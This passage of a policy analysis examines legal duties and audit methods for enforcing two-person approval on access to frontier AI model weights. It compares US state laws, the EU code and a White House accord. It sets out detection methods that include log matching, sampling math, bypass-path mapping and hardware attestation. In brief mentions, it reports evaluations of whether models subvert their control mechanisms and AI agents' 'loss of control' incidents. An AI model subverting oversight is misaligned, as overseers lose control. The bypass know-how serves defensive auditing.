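The state laws place their main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires these companies to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including protecting unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use the same clause.

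The words "internal or external" mean that the clause covers insiders, but the company chooses how to stop them. The clause mentions only modification and transfer, so a company could argue that it need not describe who may open the weights without copying them. That argument is weak in practice because opening a file and copying it are hard to separate.

New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law,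 and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version has no outside audit or whistleblower protections, though earlier drafts had both.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement in a law its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state to require an audit from frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, with some duties following a year later.

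The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes both the framework and the annual audit compulsory from 1 January 2028. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

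The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The audit covers the duty to comply with the framework, so the auditor should look for a second approver if the framework requires one. If it doesn't, the auditor may still describe the approval system when assessing internal controls, but can't call the lack of a second approver a deviation. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

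All three states have a narrow rule on reporting theft. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that part of the definition, a company whose entire model was stolen would have no duty to tell the state until someone was injured or killed. The European code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory should report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

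### Voluntary agreements in Washington

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Developers are to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and others were still urging the president to publish the voluntary framework that supports the order, so the public could not tell whether it covered access to weights.

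On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could test two-party control if a company counts it among its internal controls, but that term could equally mean monitoring. NDTV Profit also reported that the accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory could drop its second approver without being fined under it.

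The state laws may not last in their present form. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that federal law override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted the proposal by the start of summer 2026. California's law already does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If Congress overrode all three laws without replacing them, a published promise about two-party control would lose most of the legal force described here.

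| Rule | Whom it binds | What the company publishes | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The code binds signatories; the Act binds all providers of models with systemic risk | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary | The Commission's AI Office | Under the Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code from July 2025; enforcement of the Act from August 2026 |
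| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework and a report on each new model | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Framework "in detail" and a report on each new model | No routine audit; a state office can make rules and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
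| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Framework, a report on each new model and a redacted audit | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No publication duty reported | An external auditor | None | Signed September 2026 |

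### A company promises a second approver, then skips the step

Suppose the hypothetical developer is large enough for all three state laws to apply and has signed the European code. Its framework includes the sentence "A second employee approves every request to open the weights of our frontier models." In the spring of 2028, with a launch approaching, managers let a team of 12 engineers open the weights without a second employee's approval for six weeks, and nobody steals anything.

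In California, the company's failure to comply with its own framework is enough for a penalty. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was harmed or that any data left the company. Good faith does not excuse this breach, because California's good-faith exception covers only statements. The same reasoning applies in New York and Illinois.

The company commits a further violation if it claims during those six weeks that it is following its framework. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. That might protect the company if one rogue administrator had secretly switched off the approval step, but here the managers who granted the exemption knew the claim was untrue.

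The size of the possible penalty is much less clear, because none of the laws defines what counts as one violation. If each engineer opens the weights once every working day, the team has 360 unapproved sessions. The California limit is $1 million if the managers' decision counts as one violation, and $360 million if every session counts as one. Counting every session gives a limit of $1.078 billion in New York or Illinois, where each violation after the first can cost $3 million. A court may well prefer to count one decision as one violation.

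The managers could have exempted the team lawfully by having the company amend its framework. A company can do this if it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it. Having to explain in public why 12 people no longer needed approval is a deterrent, although a four-week exemption might be over before the company had to publish anything.

The Illinois auditor should report the episode if it was a material deviation. A strict auditor would call it material because the exempt engineers could have taken the whole model, but a lenient one might disagree because six weeks of access by 12 people is a small part of a year's access.

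In Europe, signatories of the code promise to carry out the measures in their frameworks, so the company has broken the code. Its next yearly assessment should list the lapse and the reason for it. A fine is less certain because the Commission would have to find that security had become inadequate under the AI Act, and the company could cite its monitoring and its limit on outgoing data in its defense.

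It also matters where the company made the promise. If the company had made it only in a blog post, skipping the step would not obviously breach the framework. The attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, which has a good-faith exception. Anthropic mentions a second approver in its Risk Reports but not in its main policy, so the attorney general would have to show that a Risk Report is part of Anthropic's framework before treating a skipped approval as a breach.

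### If the text promises only "strong access controls"

Now suppose the framework's most specific sentence on access is "We protect model weights with strong access controls", and the same managers grant the same exemption.

| Rule | Promise of a second approver | Promise of "strong access controls" |
|---|---|---|
| California | Violation | Probably no violation |
| New York | Violation | Skipping approval is probably lawful, but the text may not be detailed enough |
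| Illinois | Violation, which the auditor should report if material | Probably no violation, though the auditor may describe the weakness |
| EU code and AI Act | Breach of the code; breach of the Act if security became inadequate | Breach of the Act if security became inadequate; the AI Office should still receive a full description |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

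The engineers still log in with hardware keys, and the system still records what they open, so the company can call its controls strong. To prove otherwise, the attorney general would need experts to testify that strong controls include a second approver, and the company's experts could answer that none of NIST's standard baselines includes one. The attorney general would have a better case that the sentence was misleading if the company had abandoned nearly all its controls.

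New York requires a description "in detail," wording that neither California nor Illinois uses. One short sentence on access controls hardly amounts to a detailed description, so the attorney general could seek a penalty for the document itself, whether or not anyone skipped approval.

A prosecutor in any of the three states might also cite the legal definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols". Under that definition, an internal manual that requires a second approver could count as part of the company's framework, even though the public has seen only the vague sentence. The company would answer that its framework is the document it published. If the prosecutor won, vague public wording would protect companies less, but they would have a new reason not to write their procedures down.

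### Why companies may write vaguely, and what counters it

A lawyer choosing between the two sentences would pick the vague one, because any failure to keep the precise promise could be a violation, and California's law provides no benefit for making it. A company with excellent security and a precise framework can therefore face more legal risk than a careless company with a vague one.

The fines alone do not explain much, since $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Such a company would probably worry more about the publicity and about a lawsuit that opens its internal records to the state's lawyers. The law is also not the only cause of vague wording. OpenAI's change from "requires" in 2024 to "e.g." in its 2026 framework for regulators fits the theory, but Anthropic removed its commitment to multi-party controls almost a year before California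 enacted its law. Anthropic also continued to describe its second approver in 2026, when the law was in force.

A developer can reduce its risk without becoming vague by stating its exceptions. For example, the commitment "A second employee approves every request, except for five emergency accounts whose use we review the next day" is precise, and the company can use those accounts without breaking it. Outsiders also learn where the bypass is, but only in general terms that would help a thief very little.

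If a company thinks even that would reveal too much, the state laws let it redact text to protect cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A redacted commitment is harder to evade than a vague one because the full wording still exists, and in Illinois the auditor can read it and compare it with what the company did.

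Employees can also reveal that a company isn't doing what it promised. California and Illinois protect "covered employees" who reasonably believe that their company has violated the law and report it to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the exempt team may not qualify and may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Precise wording helps here too, because a missing approval is much easier to report than access controls that seem less than strong.

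The most direct remedy is a legal minimum that applies regardless of what the company has written. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. It cites the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had already passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and safeguards. Under that version, the attorney general could have asked whether it was reasonable to let 12 people each open the weights alone, and the company could not have settled the question by pointing to "strong access controls". The 2026 amendment replaced that version with disclosure duties close to California's.

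A minimum standard could also specify two-party control, worded like the completed version of NIST's AC-3(2) described earlier. A legislature that did this would have to allow for better designs, such as the sealed hardware RAND proposed.

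## How an outsider could check that approval is enforced

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's security more than once, but the company did not state in its May 2025 report on ASL-3 whether any of them checked that a single employee cannot open the weights. It cites third-party audits of the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, four certificates and attestations, and simulated attacks by hired experts. Any of these could have covered the approval step, but Anthropic did not describe their scope, which a company and its auditor normally agree on in advance.

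### What audits and certificates can show

In a design audit, the auditor reads how requests, approvals and expiry should work and looks for gaps, such as an administrator who can add himself to the list of approvers. Anthropic wrote that these audits produced "important suggestions" for improving its controls, so they were evidently more than a formality. But the software may not follow the design, even if the design is good. Anthropic also did not disclose who the auditors were or whether any suggestion concerned approval.

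A SOC 2 Type 2 attestation goes further because it covers how a control worked over a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness. A Type 1 report covers only the control's design on a single date. The auditors test only the controls in the company's own description of its system, usually on samples from several months. Software companies tend to describe the product they sell, because their customers ask for the report. If a developer's description covers only the service that answers customers' questions, the auditors have no reason to look at the research storage that holds an unreleased model.

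Anthropic already held the attestation when it announced its ASL-3 protections. If it had only recently automated its approval system by then, the accountants could not have tested many months of its operation.

ISO 27001 lets the company choose many of its controls. ISO 42001 does much the same for the management of AI systems, and CSA STAR Level 2 adds an outside assessment against a list of controls for cloud services. None of them requires a second person to approve access to model weights, so a developer could hold all of them and still let one engineer access its best model's weights alone.

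A customer with the full SOC 2 report could check fairly quickly that the storage for weights is inside the audited system's boundary and that the listed controls include a colleague's approval for each access. The report describes that boundary and lists each control, how the accountants tested it and what failed. Companies normally share these reports under a confidentiality agreement, however, so the public learns only that a report exists.

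Anthropic hires attackers to test its safeguards, which is closer to what a sceptic wants. But an attacker who starts outside the company and fails to get in never reaches the approval step. To test that step, the company has to give the attacker an employee's account and see how far the attacker gets.

Without published results, people have to estimate. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind, but noted that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart co-leads the task force on SL5 and talks to the laboratories, so her guess is better informed than most, but she named no company and described no method. Her guess is also weak evidence about approval, because RAND's list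 for SL2 does not include a second approver, and a company can run an approval system and still fall short of SL3 for other reasons.

Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Even a flawless approval system for a company's main storage may give it no control over these copies.

### Finding every copy and every path

A tester needs an exact claim to try to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach for developers' claims about models that covertly work against them. It suits approval even better, because software either opens a file or refuses. The claim might be that a second employee approves every occasion on which a person opens the weights of a frontier model. (The 262 controls in RAND's new catalogue could serve for a wider audit, but an auditor would still need a claim this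 specific to test approval.)

In a full test, the tester lists every copy of the weights and every path to them, reads the rules that the machines enforce, checks the storage system's own log against the approvals, tries to access the weights without approval, reviews the exceptions, and later repeats all of these steps.

The list of copies comes first because the later steps cover only the copies on it. Training alone produces many, because developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Developers also keep backups, compressed versions, copies on production servers in several regions, and versions that researchers have fine-tuned for experiments, and cloud partners hold further copies.

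The developer can supply a first list of copies of the weights, but the tester needs her own way to find any it leaves out. If the hypothetical developer lists eight copies of its two-terabyte model, 16 terabytes in all, but pays for 40 terabytes in the same storage accounts, she asks what fills the other 24. Records of training jobs show where each job saved its checkpoints, and a search for very large files may turn up a copy that someone made for a quick test and forgot. That search would probably miss a copy that a thief had cut into small encrypted pieces.

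For each copy of the weights, the tester works out who could read it, whether directly or through several moves. An engineer without permission to read a backup may be able to edit the membership of a group that has it. A technician may be able to restore the backup onto a machine he controls. The tester can draw accounts, groups, keys and machines as points, with an arrow wherever control of one gives control of another. The claim holds if every route from one person's account to the weights passes through the approval step, so any route that remains when she deletes that point is a bypass. Security testers already use software to map ordinary company networks in this way.

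The tester must draw the arrows from the live settings, since a handbook describes only what the company intended. She should export the settings herself with a read-only account, or watch an administrator do it. She should also compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the approval software in use with the fingerprint of the version that reviewers approved. If they differ, someone has changed the program since the review.

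### Matching the storage log against approvals

An auditor testing an approval rule will naturally ask for the approval records, which omit any access that nobody requested. She might sample 25 requests, find a second name on each and pass the control, even though someone had read the weights through a forgotten backup without filing a request. Checking every approval record would not reveal that access.

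The storage system's log, which records every time an account reads a file, is much better evidence than the approval records. At 40 approved sessions a week, the hypothetical developer has 2,080 approvals in a year. If its storage log shows 2,101 sessions in which a person's account read the weights, then 21 sessions, or about 1 per cent, had no approval. The approval records alone would still show a failure rate of zero.

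A program checks each session in the storage log for an approval that names the same account and model, covers the time when the weights were read, and was given by someone other than the requester. A session without such an approval is a possible bypass. If an approval has no matching session, the engineer usually changed her mind, but if she remembers opening the weights that day, the log is incomplete.

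The tester checks automated accounts separately because they read the weights all day and would otherwise dominate the comparison. For each account, the tester confirms that it read the weights using only the machine and program named in its exemption. If an automated account read them from an engineer's workstation instead, that is a finding, just as a missing approval is.

All of this depends on a complete log. Some cloud services do not record who reads a stored file unless the customer turns that on. To check, the tester can open a harmless marked file in the same storage, note the time, and see whether the entry appears. She should also find out who can pause or edit the log. Ideally, the storage system sends each entry straight to a machine that the storage administrators do not control. Even a complete storage log won't show someone copying the weights from a server where another person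 has already loaded them, so the tester also needs the servers' own logs.

#### How many sessions to sample

An auditor who samples the storage log instead of checking every entry can easily miss a rare failure. If a share p of sessions lacked approval, a random sample of n sessions includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 25, a common sample size for a control that runs many times a week, that probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the auditor needs to sample 299 sessions, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

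| Share of sessions without approval | Chance that 25 picks include one | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a very long log. For the developer's 2,101 sessions, about 280 picks would be enough, because the auditor never draws the same session twice.

Finding no unapproved sessions in a sample of 299 makes a failure rate of 1 per cent or more unlikely, but up to about 20 could remain in the year, and a thief needs only one. If the log contains exactly one unapproved session, a sample of 299 has a 14 per cent chance of including it.

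Matching the whole log is therefore worthwhile, and it takes little effort because a spreadsheet can compare two lists of this length. A reviewer's time is better spent checking a sample of the approved sessions for things a spreadsheet can't judge, such as whether the stated reason made sense and whether the engineer did what she said she would.

### Trying to get in without approval

The log shows only what people have done, so the tester has to run her own tests to find out what they could do. She can, for instance, make the seven attempts listed earlier for NIST's dual authorization control. Instead of using the real weights, the developer can put a file of random numbers in the same storage under the same rules for her to try to open. She should choose where the file goes, because the developer might otherwise put it in the best-guarded part of the storage.

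An outside tester can start by trying to open the weights file with an ordinary engineer's account, but the accounts of a storage administrator, a backup operator and someone who can change the approval software matter more. If any of these accounts can open the file alone, the claim that access requires two people's approval is false. When every attempt fails, the tester has ruled out only the routes she tried, and another tester may think of a better one.

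An outsider can also test the human approvers, perhaps by submitting 20 requests with false or weak reasons, without warning them. If they approve three, the control has failed even though the software worked correctly. If they refuse all 20, that is encouraging, but the sample is small. Approvers who let through 14 per cent of such requests would still refuse all 20 about one time in twenty. Staff may resent being tested this way, so a company should probably tell them in general terms that such tests happen.

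#### Exceptions, and coming back

After sessions are matched to approvals, every session without an approval should have an explanation in the developer's list of exceptions. Of the developer's 21 unapproved sessions, perhaps 17 came from its five emergency accounts, and a colleague reviewed each one the next day. The other four are failures, however good the rest of the company's security is.

The tester also asks who granted each exception, why, and when it ends. Anthropic left out these details when it acknowledged exceptions in its own controls. The tester needs them as well as a count of exceptions, because one account with permanent access can add more exposure than all the approved sessions combined, as in the earlier comparison of account-hours.

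Settings can also change after a tester leaves. In the earlier example, managers exempted 12 engineers from approval for six weeks before a launch. A tester who inspects the settings on one random day of the year has about a 12 per cent chance of visiting during those weeks. With evenly spaced visits every three months the chance is 46 per cent, and with monthly visits she can't miss them. All of these figures hold only if nobody restores the rule just before she arrives. If the developer has kept a complete log, she can match the whole year's sessions to approvals whenever she visits.

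### Who could run the test

Accountants who do SOC 2 audits already know how to do most of this checking. A developer would need to include access to weights in the audit's scope and agree that the auditors draw their samples from the storage log. A large customer could insist on both. But the developer pays the auditors and helps set the scope, so what the audit checks depends on whether anyone asks for these terms.

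#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could verify whether a company "is keeping its safety commitments", but says that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report.

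Anthropic has moved faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The test of approval requires only accounts, file names, times and settings, so these restrictions don't prevent it. However, METR may not be able to see the storage logs, because a company's risk assessors don't necessarily have access to its security systems.

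Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need approval before they publish anything.

METR's earlier reviews rested on weaker evidence than a log. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on them. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also relied on material that Anthropic supplied. A written answer from Anthropic that a second employee approves each request would give METR the same claim the public has, perhaps with more detail. METR could check that claim independently if one of its employees exported the storage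 log herself and matched it against the approved requests.

OpenAI's assessment programme, announced on 16 November, covers how models behave, and none of its four assessors is assigned to check who accesses the weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and at monitoring, and that Goodfire analyses models during training.

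Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

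Under one of Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had opened the weights without approval for six weeks, Apollo would need the storage log to establish that. If Apollo didn't have the log and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

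Extending these programmes to weight access would fit the assessors' reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

Checking access to weights is a far smaller job than auditing a whole AI laboratory. Two people could match a year of sessions to approvals in a short time, although finding every copy of the weights would take them longer. The common objection that outside teams are too small is probably right about a whole laboratory. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

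Ensuring that evaluators are independent is harder. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Companies pay their SOC 2 auditors too, but those auditors are accountants who work under their profession's rules on independence. Embedded evaluators have no such rules yet.

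#### Regulators and employees

Regulators can demand records that a company would rather keep private, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. Otherwise, regulators tend to investigate after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may make internal records public, but those incidents concern what AI agents did, and the lawyers may never ask who accessed the weights. An investigator who asked a year or two later would need the storage logs to have been kept, and a law requiring this would cost developers little.

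An employee may know about things an outsider wouldn't think to look for, such as a copy of the weights on an old server or a spoken agreement to skip approval until the launch. If the employee gives an auditor a date and an account name, the auditor can find the relevant log entry directly instead of sampling the log.

But employees have to feel safe enough to speak. In October OpenAI fired three people for what a spokesperson described as violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Staff with that fear are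 unlikely to tell an evaluator about a bypass, whoever is right about the dismissals.

### What hardware attestation can prove

Attestation lets a computer prove to another machine which software it is running. A chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine whose measurement is on an approved list.

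The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, is meant for weights that leave the developer's own servers, for example because a customer wants to run the model on its own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The program that needs the weights asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once. The processor, and the graphics chip if the rules require it, then signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the program and a temporary key for the reply. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether those certificates have been revoked, and whether the statement is fresh. It releases the decryption key only if everything matches, and encrypts it so that only that program can use it.

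Anyone can try the public demonstration, but it proves little about real hardware because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests in the public suite check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics chips. OPAQUE, which makes the product, says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. A developer would still have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

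Even on real hardware, the exchange shows only which program received the key, not that two people agreed. If the approved program lets an administrator type commands, one administrator can read the weights on a machine that passes every check. A developer could fix this by having the broker require two employees' signatures before releasing a key for human access. An outsider would then have to verify the broker's software in the same way, because anyone who can change that software can remove the requirement.

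Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. This limit matters in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers, where the feared attacker owned the machines and had unlimited time with them. Attestation would hinder a dishonest technician at a provider, but it would not settle the critic's argument. It also covers only the copies that the developer encrypted under the scheme, so someone still has to look for any other copies.

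### Whether disclosure helps thieves

Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this private. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

But an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got sensitive information and calls both incidents near-misses. If METR had held a copy of a developer's approval log, the second group might have come close to learning who approves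 access to the weights, and could have tried to bribe them.

The tester can avoid most of this risk by running the matching program on the developer's premises and leaving with only the totals. The decoy file protects the weights during her attempts. The developer can check her report for dangerous details before she publishes it, as long as it can't remove findings merely because they are embarrassing.

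The objection to publishing a fact is strong when the fact identifies a person, a machine or a route that is still open, but weak when it is a total or concerns a security hole that the developer has closed. Thieves already know that Anthropic has a second approver because Anthropic announced it, and a control that worked only while it was secret would offer little protection.

Some published totals, such as a refusal rate of one request in 5,000, might lead a thief to conclude that a false request was worth trying. The company could show such totals to the evaluator at once and publish them a year later, after retraining its approvers. A company may also be tempted to make its published figures look better by relabelling exceptions as normal practice, so the definitions should stay the same from one report to the next.

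| Subject | Safe to publish | For the tester only |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and kinds of copies the rule covers, including backups and partners' copies | Locations and machine names |
| The rule | Number of approvers, whether the requester counts, typical and longest permission | Names of approvers |
| Sessions | Total, approved, under an exception, unexplained | The log itself |
| Exceptions | Number opened and closed, age of the oldest, account-hours | How each one works |
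| Attempts | Kinds of account tried, number that got in, number of holes closed | Methods that still work |
| The check | Who did it, who paid, the dates, what they could not examine | Working papers |

The hypothetical developer could fit most of this into a short statement twice a year:

> From January to June, people opened protected weights in 1,050 sessions. A second employee had approved 1,040 of them. Eight used emergency accounts, and a colleague reviewed each within a day. Two had no approval, and we have closed the route they used. An outside evaluator checked the full log on our premises. She did not examine copies held by our cloud partners.

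This information would be almost useless to a thief. The evaluator never checked the cloud partners' copies, which would concern a careful reader more than the two unapproved sessions that the developer found and fixed.
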